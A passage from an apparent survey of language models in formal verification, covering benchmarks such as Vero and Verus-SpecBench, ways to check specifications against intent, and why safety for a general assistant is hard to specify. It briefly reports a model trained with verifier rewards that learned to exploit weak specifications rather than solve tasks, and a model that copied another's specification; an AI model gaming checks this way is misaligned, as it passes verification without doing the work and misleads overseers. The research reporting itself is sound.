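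The differences between languages probably have several causes. In Verus, the model has to handle the limits of machine integers, whereas Dafny's integers are unbounded. Models have mostly learned Lean from mathematics, and in this test they got feedback only a handful of times, while a person using Lean sees the state of the proof after every step. The low Lean figure may therefore be due as much to the test's simple repair loop as to the models.

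The tasks are small. Most require one function, and a solution typically fits in under 100 lines. Some successes also relied on flawed specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of the original task. Weak specifications are easier to meet, so they are probably more common among the successes than in the whole benchmark.

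Training can make this problem worse. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever Dafny accepted its program. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended tasks. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its attempts, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from exploiting weak specifications.

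Better search also helped. Tan built a system that splits a Lean proof into smaller goals, attempts each one, and revises the pieces that fail. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, it raised an unchanged model's success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. Results on CLEVER suggest that newer models and more elaborate set-ups do much better. The nine 2025 models together solved about 13 of its 161 tasks, while in the 2026 audit Claude completed 34 proofs against the faulty specifications alone.

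### From single functions to repositories

Real programs consist of many functions that depend on one another, and a proof about one function may rely on lemmas about several others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can handle these dependencies. It uses 43 software projects, or parts of them, translated into Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. In an example about a bank ledger, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The models worked as *agents*, which means that they could edit files, run Lean and decide what to try next, for up to 90 minutes per run.

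| Agent's model | Repositories finished, writing code and proofs | Repositories finished, with the code supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium setting | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The gap between the two GPT-5.5 rows shows how much the results depend on the computation a team is willing to buy. The time limit also mattered, since both Claude models were often still writing proofs when the 90 minutes ran out.

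The strongest agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code. It proved every specification in 27 of the 43 repositories and left an average of about 21 unproved in each of the other 16. If failures were independent, it would fully prove a repository with 63 specifications, the average number, only about once in 5,000 tries. According to Ye and colleagues, the unproved specifications in a repository typically depend on the same few invariants, which the agent never found.

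An 87.3% success rate doesn't mean that 87.3% of the labour has gone, because a person who takes over an unfinished repository has to start with the invariants, which took most of the effort in the first stage of seL4. In the finished repositories too, lemmas that the agents had written for themselves typically made up more than 70% of the proof, and nearly every solution used some lemma for several specifications. The other runs that wrote their own code proved a specification 84% of the time when it needed no such lemma in the strongest agent's proof, but 51% of the time when it needed a chain of four or more.

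Agents had the most trouble with specifications that require an output to account for all the relevant inputs, and failed on 47% of them. One such requirement is that a sorting program must not lose any of the numbers it is given.

Agents that wrote their own code sometimes chose a simpler algorithm than the original. Ye and colleagues found five such runs, in which the agents proved all 250 specifications. The same agents had proved only 201 with the original code. The simpler algorithms were correct but less efficient, so a company that wants the faster original still needs the harder proof.

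### Large systems and upkeep

By late 2025, language models had removed most of the labour of proof for a single short function in Dafny. The best agent of 2026 can often do the same in Lean for a group of related functions. These are large changes in two years. In April 2025, Heiser predicted that automatic provers would not soon handle anything as complex as seL4. That prediction now deserves less confidence, partly because he was writing about logic solvers, and language models can also write proofs for proof assistants, the kind of tool that the seL4 team used.

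But Vero's repositories are much smaller than seL4. Some of the original projects run to tens of thousands of lines, yet the strongest agent's median solution has 65 lines of code and about 1,080 lines of proof, not counting the definitions that Ye and colleagues supplied. The seL4 proof is about 150 times as long as that median proof. If proof size really grows with the square of specification size, success on small repositories is weak evidence of success on large ones, especially for a system that can't be divided into modules. Vero also has no programs in which several processes run at once and the order of events matters, which are an important class of software. Tan tried a Lean benchmark based on a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses, and called the first results weak.

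A verified program's proof has to be kept up to date as the code changes. If a model can prove a short function correct in minutes, it can do so again after every change, and nobody has to repair the old proof. A large system has too much proof to redo each time, and seL4's reply permissions show that a small change can disturb invariants throughout the program. Vero gives only indirect evidence about maintenance. On the harder repositories, agents that rewrote one function often broke proofs in other files, and when a proof was stuck they usually kept working on it instead of changing the code. Ye and colleagues leave tests of maintenance to future work. A team that wants to verify a large program and change it every week therefore can't yet tell from these benchmarks whether a model would keep the proof up to date or whether the team would need its own proof experts for as long as the program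 is in use.

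## Whether language models write specifications that match what was meant

Even an up-to-date proof is only as good as its specification, which the optimists expect language models to write or at least draft. In the CLEVER audit, the agents' specifications counted as valid for up to 98.8% of tasks, but the agents made most of those judgements themselves. Other tests from 2026 give figures between 1% and 96%.

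### Running a specification on test cases

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Verus-SpecBench, a benchmark built from 581 problems on Codeforces, a programming contest website. A model reads a problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. It can spend up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem running the verifier and revising its draft. It sees three sample tests, all of which the specification should accept.

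The benchmark needs no reference specifications. If Verus can't settle a test case by proof, a compiler turns the specification into a program that accepts or rejects that case. The hidden tests are of four kinds:

| Test case | What a faithful specification does | Average number per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | the precondition accepts it | 80 |
| Invalid input | the precondition rejects it | 21 |
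| Correct output | the postcondition accepts it | 78 |
| Wrong output | the postcondition rejects it | 55 |

Plausible wrong outputs are hard to invent, but Codeforces has a large supply of them. After a program passes the official tests, other contestants may try to "hack" it by finding an input on which it fails. If they succeed, the program's output for that input is the result of a real contestant's mistake.

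A specification has to handle every test case correctly to pass. The last column ignores the cases it should reject:

| Model | Passes all tests | Passes the tests of what to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

About 19% of Codex's specifications accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't. The three lowest-ranked models often failed earlier, by writing specifications that didn't compile.

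Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that Codex had failed to specify, all of which have exactly one right output for every input, and Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them (82%). This suggests that Codex's specifications didn't usually fail because it had misread the problem. It doesn't show that specifying is harder than programming in general, because the study chose problems on which specifying had failed.

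Codex also passed different problems in different runs. It passed between 56% and 58% of the problems in each of three runs, but only 35% in all three runs and 76% in at least one, so the result for about 41% of the problems depended on the run.

Codex rejected most of its faulty specifications when it reviewed them, but it still approved too many. It judged 527 specifications that compiled, of which 191 had failed a test. It approved 49 of those 191 (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. Keeping only the approved specifications would have reduced the share of faulty ones from 36% to 14%. The real shares may be higher, since a specification can pass every test and still be wrong.

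### One that is too weak and one that is too strong

One Codeforces problem gives two numbers, l and r, and asks for a way to split all the whole numbers from l to r into pairs. The two numbers in a pair must have no common factor greater than 1. For the numbers from 3 to 6, the pairs (3, 4) and (5, 6) are a correct answer. Codex's postcondition contained this test for each pair (a, b), in simplified notation:

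```
l ≤ a ≤ r  and  l ≤ b ≤ r  and  a ≠ b
and  (a is odd or b is odd)
```

The last line excludes only a common factor of 2. Two hacked programs had answered (4, 5) and (3, 6), and Codex's specification accepted both, although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. The flaw is easy to miss in a review because the line is true of every correct answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake on another problem. It described the correct output in terms of unions of intervals, and its postcondition rejected correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 successfully specified the same problem with a simpler, column-by-column description.

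An incomplete precondition can also make a specification too strong. One problem guarantees that at least n − 1 of n given rectangles share a point, and both Codex and Gemini omitted this guarantee. A program then has to work on inputs that will never occur, including some that may have no right answer. A failed proof would probably reveal either of these two faults, but not the one that allows (3, 6).

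### Scores that depend on a prover

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report much lower scores on easier tasks. They asked six models to write Rocq specifications for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and gave them both the English description and a correct Python solution for each exercise. Experts also wrote a specification for each exercise, and others reviewed it.

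The COINS evaluation method also uses test cases, but it doesn't run the specification. Rocq specifications can contain statements that no computer can evaluate directly, so a language model has to prove that the specification accepts each correct output. For sorting, one such proof would show that [1, 3, 3] is in order and is a rearrangement of [3, 1, 3]. Each exercise has about 756 of these cases. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs because it had done best on the experts' specifications. It had up to three attempts at each proof.

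| Author of the specifications | Compile | Proof found for the first case | Proofs found for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | not reported | 75.6% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 46.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 45.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 12.2% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 15.2% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.9% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

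The experts' row changes how all the other rows should be read. If most of the experts' specifications are right, their low score in the last column comes mainly from the prover's failures. Even a prover that succeeded on 99.84% of cases, each independent of the others, would complete all 756 for only about 30% of correct specifications.

Of the 128 Gemini specifications that compiled, 46 (36%) passed every case, a higher rate than the experts'. Gemini's specifications probably compiled more often on the easier exercises, so the higher rate doesn't show that Gemini is better than the experts. But we can't conclude from COINS that its specifications were worse either.

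COINS is better evidence about syntax. The three strongest models wrote 156 specifications that didn't compile, and in 45% of these the main error was confusing types, such as using natural numbers where Rocq expected integers. COINS discards a specification that doesn't compile, whereas Verus-SpecBench lets the model read the error message and try again.

COINS also includes ten wrong outputs per exercise, but these eliminated none of the 107 specifications that had passed the earlier stages. Yang and colleagues explain this partly by the variety of their correct cases. I don't find that convincing, because a specification that accepts everything would pass any number of correct cases. They also count a wrong output as rejected if the model classifies it as rejected without proof, or fails to prove that the specification accepts it. The method could therefore miss many specifications that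 are too weak.

### When the program is wrong

A model that is given a correct program can write a good specification by describing what the program does, but if the program has a bug, this shortcut copies the bug into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. The models received the problem and a program, with no hint about whether the program was correct, and had to write a specification for Frama-C, an automatic verifier for C, together with the loop invariants it needs.

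One of the correct programs counts the cells in a growing diamond shape. The shape of order 1 is a single cell, and each later shape adds every cell that shares a side with the one before. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it wrote this, again in simplified notation:

```
requires  0 ≤ n ≤ 32768
ensures   result = 2·n·(n − 1) + 1
```

The second line repeats the program's return statement, so Frama-C proves it immediately. The number 32,768 is the largest n for which the result fits in a 32-bit integer, and it doesn't appear in the problem. The specification is also slightly too strong, because it requires the result to be 1 when n = 0, a case the problem doesn't define.

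No harm is done here because the program is correct. Suppose, however, that the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n − 1. Copying the return statement would then give:

```
ensures   result = 2·n·(n + 1) + 1
```

Frama-C would accept the program, although it now returns 5 cells for the shape of order 1.

When GPT-5.5 also saw the problem, its specification followed the text more closely, defining the count as 1 for the first shape and adding 4(n − 1) cells at each step. This version would rule out the faulty formula, but Frama-C couldn't verify the correct program against it because that takes a proof by induction, which the tool didn't find automatically. The same thing seems to have happened elsewhere. Across the three models and the 500 correct programs, verification succeeded 23% of the time when the models saw only the code, and 18% when they also saw the problem. Judging specifications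 by whether verification succeeds can therefore favour the one that is further from the requirement.

For a faulty program, verification against a faithful specification should fail. These are the results for the 903 faulty programs:

| Specification | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the problem | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, but verification fails anyway | 156 | 103 | 109 |
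| Follows the program's error, so verification succeeds | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Too weak to expose the error, so verification succeeds | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Not classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Doesn't compile | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs, but that figure is rough because Wang and colleagues classified the specifications automatically, by running them on up to 40 test cases. They counted a specification as faithful if verification failed and it accepted fewer than 60% of the wrong outputs, so even an impossible specification that rejects everything would count. However, people who examined a sample of 150 specifications judged 41 to be faithful, compared with 29 for the automatic method. The specifications that the method couldn't classify add more uncertainty. GPT-5.5 tended to write complicated specifications that the method couldn't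 handle, and if all 303 of these were faithful, its share would rise from 26% to 60%.

The few copied specifications are the ones that would mislead a user. With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C verified 126 of the 500 correct programs and 33 of the 903 faulty ones. If half of a company's programs were faulty, about 13% of those that passed verification would be faulty with GPT-5.5's specifications, and about 39% with GPT-5.4-mini's.

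More rounds of revision didn't reliably solve the problem. Wang and colleagues built a procedure that infers the requirement without using the code, then revises the specification using Frama-C's messages and a language model's judgement. It raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and got worse with further ones. A message that verification has failed doesn't show whether the specification or the program is wrong.

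The models also ran without their reasoning mode in these tests, so they didn't work through a problem before answering, and that probably matters a lot. On 557 of the programs, Wang and colleagues tried HoarePrompt, a method in which the model describes in English what is true at each point in the program and then judges whether the program is correct. GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs this way and only 6% of the faulty ones, using more than four times as much text as it needed to write a specification. So it could often detect a mismatch between problem and program even when it couldn't express the requirement in a form that Frama-C could use, though its English judgement came without a proof.

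### Newer models and real software

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tested newer models, at least three of the four with reasoning on. Its tool looks for programming tasks whose tests contradict the task description. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. Another agent translates the tests, and a third connects the translation to the specification. If the specification and the tests disagree, Lean can certify the conflict. The main experiment used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, with the tests altered to contradict the issue.

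An annotator with experience in Lean examined 60 of the certificates, 15 for each model:

| Model | Faithful | Weak | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

Overall, 52 of the 60 (87%) were faithful. With a sample of this size, the true share among certificates could plausibly be from 76% to 93%. This result is weaker evidence about specifications in general, because the sample contains only cases in which the tool had found the conflict and certified it, which happened for about half of the tasks. The specifications that produced no certificate may well have been less faithful.

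Some certificates were correct for a bad reason. In one, the altered test required an error message where the issue called for none, so the verdict of disagreement was right. Lean accepted the proof, but it would have done so whatever the test required, because the connecting code reported a disagreement without comparing anything.

SpecGuard did best on much simpler material, the small Lean tasks in the VERINA benchmark. Its specifications were provably equivalent to the human-written ones for 180 of the 187 tasks in this experiment (96%). This is good but not conclusive evidence that they match what was meant, because some of VERINA's entries have faults. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so the models may have seen its specifications during training.

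### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. In the study of C programs, leaving out the specifications that didn't compile and those that nobody could classify raises the faithful share to 54% or 55% for all three models. In Verus-SpecBench, 64% of the Codex specifications that compiled passed every test. The comparison is rough because the unclassified specifications may differ from the rest, but 55% and 64% are much closer than the headline figures of 25% and 78%.

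Other differences come from what the models had to do:

| Test | Input | Chance to correct the specification | What success required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus-SpecBench | problem only | yes, with the verifier | right answers on all test cases |
| COINS | description and correct program | no | a proof for every correct case |
| C programs, faulty | problem and faulty program | no, in the main test | failed verification and enough wrong outputs rejected |
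| SpecGuard on VERINA | small programming task | yes, with Lean | a proof of equivalence to a human specification |

The low scores in COINS come mostly from failed proofs and from syntax errors that the models had no chance to fix. The low scores for the C programs come from syntax errors, unclassifiable results and a tendency to copy wrong programs, in models run with reasoning switched off. The 96% on VERINA comes from newer models, help from a compiler in fixing errors, and small tasks.

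Results also vary by model. On Verus-SpecBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex scored 20 percentage points apart with the same problems and tools. I would give this benchmark the most weight, because it tests for both kinds of error and doesn't depend on a prover succeeding. On that evidence, a strong model of early 2026 wrote a wrong specification for a clearly stated contest problem at least a fifth of the time. Newer models are probably better, but SpecGuard's audit is too small and selective to show by how much.

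### What the tasks leave out

Nearly all of these tasks are short and self-contained, with known right answers. A Codeforces problem gives the range of every input, and thousands of contestants have reason to look for ambiguities. Somebody has already decided what the program should do, which takes most of the time when specifying a cash machine. In Lahiri's terms, the tests mainly measure autoformalization, because the text is complete and the model has to translate it. Wang and colleagues note that requirements in industry are usually less detailed and more ambiguous.

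SWE-bench is the exception, since its issues are requests about real software. They are also less complete. Biyani and Dvijotham found that in 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour the issue never specified. One issue was about the dimensions of stacked matrices, but the altered test checked a number in a matrix product. SpecGuard correctly returned no verdict there. But each issue is a request to change an existing program, and the surrounding code already determines many details that a requirements document for a new system would have to specify.

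The chance of a wrong specification also grows with the size of the system. Suppose a system has 20 functions, each with its own specification, and a model gets each one right 78% of the time. If the errors were independent, all 20 would be right less than 1% of the time. Even at the 96% that SpecGuard reached on VERINA, at least one of the 20 would be wrong in about half of such systems.

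## How to check a specification against what people want

A person then has to find the wrong specification among the 20, because a verifier can't check whether a specification matches what people want. Human judgement is slow and sometimes mistaken, so the useful methods require it in as few cases as possible.

### Testing against known answers

The cheapest method reuses answers that people already have. A test consists of an input and a right output, which the specification should accept. A tool then alters the output, and the specification should reject the altered version. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turned this into two measures for a postcondition R:

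```
acceptance:       R(i, o) is true for every test with input i and right output o
rejection score:  altered outputs that R rejects / all altered outputs
```

If a specification fails the first measure, either it is too strong or the test is wrong. A low score on the second suggests that the specification is too weak. Neither measure requires a program, so a team can use both before writing one.

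Lahiri tried both measures on GPT-4's specification for the common elements of two lists, the one that reviewers had labelled "strong". In simplified notation, it is:

```
for every x:  x is in result  →  x is in a and x is in b
no value occurs twice in result
```

One of the tests has a = [3, 4, 5, 6] and b = [5, 7, 4, 10], so the common elements are 4 and 5. The one-way arrow doesn't require either of them to be in the result. Replacing → with ↔ ("exactly when") adds this requirement:

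| Result | Right? | With → | With ↔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [5, 4] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | no | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | no | accepts | rejects |
| [4, 6] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [4, 5, 5] | no | rejects | rejects |

The original version got a rejection score of 0.6, and the altered outputs it accepted included [4] and [5].

Lahiri applied the measures to 64 specifications, with up to five altered outputs per test. The measures mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels, but also exposed two more specifications that the reviewers had overrated. One was for the largest difference between two numbers in a list, and required only that no difference be larger than the result. For [1, 5] it accepts the correct answer, 4, but also 1,000. In at least three other cases, a specification failed because the test was wrong, such as when somebody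 had copied the cube of 5 as 25. A failed test therefore shows that the test and the specification disagree, and a person has to decide which one to correct.

The rejection score depends on the alterations. If a tool changed [4, 5] to [5, 4] when either order was correct, a faithful specification would accept the new output and lose points for it. Random changes may also differ from the mistakes programmers make, such as pairing 3 with 6 in the Codeforces problem. Lahiri's tool couldn't handle the other 89 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Many of these failures came from the crude way it read the files, but some came from Dafny's difficulty with recursive definitions and "there exists" statements, even for a single concrete input.

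*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes another way to use tests, without altering outputs. When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier relies on the second method's postcondition and ignores its code. Suppose a test calls the common-elements method on the two lists above and asserts that 5 is in the result. With the one-way arrow, Dafny can't prove the assertion, because the postcondition also allows [4]. This is a good way to find postconditions that are too weak, but it misses postconditions that no output can satisfy, such as "strictly increasing" for [3, 1, 3]. Any assertion about the output follows from such a postcondition, so the test passes.

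### Asking the user about disagreements

If nobody has written down the right answers, a tool can ask for them. TiCoder first has a language model write several programs and several tests, then runs every test on every program. If p programs pass a test and q fail it, the test's score is:

min(p, q) / max(p, q).

With ten programs, a test that splits them five to five scores 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of them. A nine-to-one split scores about 0.11. A test that all ten pass scores 0, even if it is correct, because the answer wouldn't eliminate any programs.

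In an example from Lahiri, the user wants the shared elements of two lists, and TiCoder prompts the user to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user answers no, which eliminates the programs that keep repeats. The answer also helps check a specification, because the user has confirmed that [2, 2] is wrong, and a specification without a clause excluding repeats would accept that output.

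Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried TiCoder on 15 programmers, most of them from universities. Each had three tasks, and each task came with five programs, only one of which was right. The participants had to find it, with a different kind of help for each task:

| Help | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 seconds |
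| First say whether each of two tests is right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| First supply the right output for each of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with either kind of help.

The researchers chose the tests so that correct answers would leave three or four of the five programs. A participant who guessed among those would be right 25% to 33% of the time, compared with 20% for all five, so elimination alone can't explain the improvement. Perhaps the tests also made the task clearer. Outside an experiment, the tests might be less useful, and all the programs might be wrong.

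People also gave wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the suggested output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Such a wrong answer eliminates every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip questions. Showing a suggestion seems to help, although some people might have agreed with a suggested 3.

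A larger test used a simulated user who always knew the right answer. Within five questions, the share of tasks on which the model's top suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points. Real users would presumably gain less. Lahiri also notes that generating enough different candidates takes a lot of computation for larger pieces of code.

### Refutation by proof

Some specifications are wrong whatever the user wants, because no program can meet them, like "strictly increasing" for sorting. In Vero, the benchmark of 43 Lean repositories, Ye and colleagues let AI agents submit refutations of three kinds:

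- The reference program violates one of the specifications.
- No program can meet a particular specification.
- Several specifications conflict, although a program could meet each one separately.

While preparing the benchmark, they confirmed 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the repositories this way. One conflict concerned Base64, a code that writes binary data as ordinary characters and uses "=" as filler at the end. The first specification required the program to recognise "=" as filler. The second required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, including "=". People had reviewed both specifications without noticing the conflict, but an agent proved it in one line. The proof didn't establish which specification to change, so somebody who knew Base64 had to decide that "=" should be an exception to the second.

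Of the 38 faults, 18 were mistranslated definitions and 17 were missing conditions. One group of specifications required the result of combining two strings of bits to be as long as the first. The program stops at the end of the shorter string, so combining 1101 with 10 gives two bits instead of the required four. Ye and colleagues added the precondition that both strings have the same length.

Repairs to a specification can also be wrong. Four specifications in the same repository failed for very long strings, and a second agent rejected the first attempt to correct them. Ye and colleagues then proved that the reference program meets all seven of the repository's repaired specifications. The proofs show that the specifications can be met, but a vacuous specification would have passed the same check.

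Refutation works mainly against specifications that reject correct behaviour. To show that a specification is too weak, somebody has to think of a program that should fail it and prove that the program passes. In the common-elements example, once somebody thinks of a program that always returns the empty list, a very short proof shows that it meets the one-way version.

### Expert review

A reviewer can notice a missing condition even when no test or suspicious program points to it. For AuXSpec, one researcher compared 300 specifications with their English descriptions without using AI. A finding counted only if it came with a corrected file and a test case that exposed the error. This review missed two errors that proof attempts revealed.

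One of the two had this form:

```
for every i,  i < n → A ↔ B
```

The author meant that for every i below n, A is true exactly when B is. Lean groups the symbols differently:

```
for every i,  (i < n → A) ↔ B
```

When i is n or more, the part in parentheses is automatically true, so B must also be true, which ruled out every output in this problem. The formula looks right to a person, so a reviewer can easily miss the error, even though the formula is easy to refute.

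The reviewer found only three of the five errors that proof attempts had exposed. If the reviewer caught 60% of all errors, the 12 found in the review would imply a total of about 20, six more than the 14 known. This estimate is very rough because the 60% is based on only five errors. No expert has reviewed the other 2,737 problems in the collection. Nine of the 300 reviewed problems (3%) had an error that only the reviewer caught. At the same rate, about 80 of the unreviewed problems would still contain such an error.

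Wang and colleagues also had two reviewers examine 100 specifications by their trained models, all of which had passed tests and checks by language models. The reviewers agreed on all 20 specifications that both read. Ten of the 100 were wrong, each because the model had left out a condition on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. Random tests had missed these errors because they rarely produce an input that breaks the missing condition. Such a specification requires the program to handle inputs it shouldn't have to, which usually does less harm than accepting wrong outputs. A language model can review specifications more cheaply, but Codex approved about a quarter of its own faulty ones on the Codeforces problems.

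Users who can't read Lean could review a translation back into English. There is little evidence that such translations help, and in the capture-the-flag experiment they made no significant difference. Lahiri describes plain-language explanations of formal properties as part of a largely unexplored area, and cites Clover, a system that cross-checks code, its description and its formal annotations. A translation might expose the grouping error above if software generated it from the formula as Lean parses it. If a language model instead inferred what the author meant, its translation would probably repeat the reviewer's mistake.

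### Writing the specification twice

A second person or model can write another specification from the same description, without seeing the first. A tool then looks for cases where the two differ. Without AI, this roughly doubles the work of specifying. The best evidence for this method is the CLEVER audit, which used it and found far more faulty references than another group's tests had.

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, measured how often two models agree. The texts were the entry conditions of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or blood pressure. One model turned the numerical conditions into a Dafny specification. The other read the same text and wrote a program that decides who may take part, and Dafny checked whether the two matched. These are the results for the trials on which both models produced something usable:

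| Specification by | Program by | Agree | One omits a condition | Contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even when the same model wrote both versions, they disagreed on about 40% of the trials. Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions, which told the first model to follow the exact wording and the second to infer limits that the text only implies. Nobody established the right answers, so the table doesn't show how often each model was wrong. But each disagreement gives a person a precise question to answer. If one model writes "age < 65" and the other "age ≤ 65", somebody has to ask the doctors whether a 65-year-old may take part.

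Agreement is useful evidence only if the two versions are independent. In an earlier form of the experiment, both models worked from the same list of conditions extracted from the text, and they agreed on the first attempt in 50 of 52 trials. An error in that list would have appeared in both versions. In the main experiment, one program passed because the weaker model had called the other model's specification instead of working out the conditions itself.

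Two authors can also misread the same sentence in the same way. Suppose both misread 10 of 100 requirements identically, and each misreads 10 others alone. They disagree on 20 requirements, which someone can then correct. They agree on the other 80, and 10 of those (12.5%) are wrong. Each author originally misread 20% of the requirements, so comparing their versions helps, but it misses the errors both make because the text is easy to misread.

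### Requirements that nobody thought of

All these methods need a person who knows the right answer in at least some cases. Someone has to supply the expected outputs for tests, answer TiCoder's questions, and choose which of two conflicting specifications to keep. Almost anyone can do this for a sorting program, but a clinical trial may require the doctors who designed it.

Such a person can still answer only the questions that come up. If nobody at the shop remembers that delivery to islands costs extra, no test will include an island and no reviewer will notice that the rule is missing. A second author might think of it, but two specifications can be compared only on things that both can express. Maji gave both models a fixed list of variables, and the tool set aside any condition that used a name outside the list. If the list has no variable for a patient's allergies, the two specifications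 can agree and still admit someone who is allergic to the drug.

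## How specifying safe behaviour of a general AI differs from specifying a program

A specification for sorting only has to mention two lists, the input and the output. A general AI assistant may write a tax return, advice about a rash or commands for a company's servers, and the effects depend on who reads or runs the result, so its specification might have to mention almost anything. Doctors who plan a clinical trial can at least read through their list of variables and ask what it leaves out, but nobody could write such a list for a general assistant.

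People also expect "safe" to cover more than it used to. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, write that system safety engineers worked for decades to reduce the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment. Governments and researchers now argue that defining safety as freedom from such harm is too narrow for AI. Physical injury should therefore be one of the easier harms to specify.

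### One clause for a lift and for an assistant

Take the clause "no person is injured". For a lift controller, engineers can replace it with conditions on things the controller measures or commands:

```
doors open              →  speed = 0 and the car is level with a floor
something in doorway    →  the doors are not closing
load > limit            →  speed = 0
at all times:              speed² ≤ 2 · b · distance
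```

Here b is the deceleration the brakes can deliver, and "distance" is how far the car is from the end of the shaft ahead. With b = 1 m/s² and 2 metres left, the car may travel at up to 2 m/s. If the car brakes at rate b, both sides of the last line fall equally fast, so the line stays true until the car stops. An unverified neural network could therefore choose the speed, as long as a small program checks before each step that the brakes could still stop the car in time.

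The four conditions no longer mention injury. The engineers' claim that they prevent injuries rests on a list of ways lifts hurt people, and the list is incomplete. For example, a lift that traps someone having a heart attack between two floors meets all four conditions. But a lift can only hurt people in or near it, and after an accident somebody can add the missing hazard to the list. The engineers also don't need to predict what passengers will do. The conditions concern only the car and its doors, so the world model can let passengers press any button or block the door at any moment.

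For an assistant, the obvious translation is:

```
for every message m that the assistant sends:
    P(m causes an injury) ≤ ε
```

Suppose a user asks for a plan to train for a first marathon. The world model has to predict what the user will do with the plan. If it allowed any behaviour, as the lift's model does, the user could injure somebody after any message, even a refusal, so no message would meet the clause. The model therefore has to rule out some reactions, such as running three times as far as the plan recommends. Nobody has a theory of human behaviour that would justify such exclusions for every user and every message.

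Even a perfect model of the reader wouldn't be enough to formalise "causes", because the word requires a comparison. A runner who follows a sensible plan may still break a bone, and might have trained more dangerously without it. Nobody can finish the formalisation without deciding what to compare the plan with. The assistant also has no equivalent of the lift's brakes, because it can't take back a message that someone has already read.

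*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) raises a different difficulty, which is that an AI system may not share our concepts. For example, Asimov's First Law, adapted to say that no AI system may injure a human being, presupposes that the system shares our concept of injury. Guaranteed safe AI partly avoids this difficulty because a verifier applies the specification, so the AI doesn't have to understand it. But some versions use a neural network to recognise concepts that nobody can define, and then that network's concept of injury has to match ours.

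### What a formal definition of harm needs

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a way to make the missing comparison. Their definition starts from a *causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. It adds a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome and a *default utility*, which is roughly what the person could expect. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

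```
1. the utility of the actual outcome is below the default
2. the event, rather than some alternative event, caused
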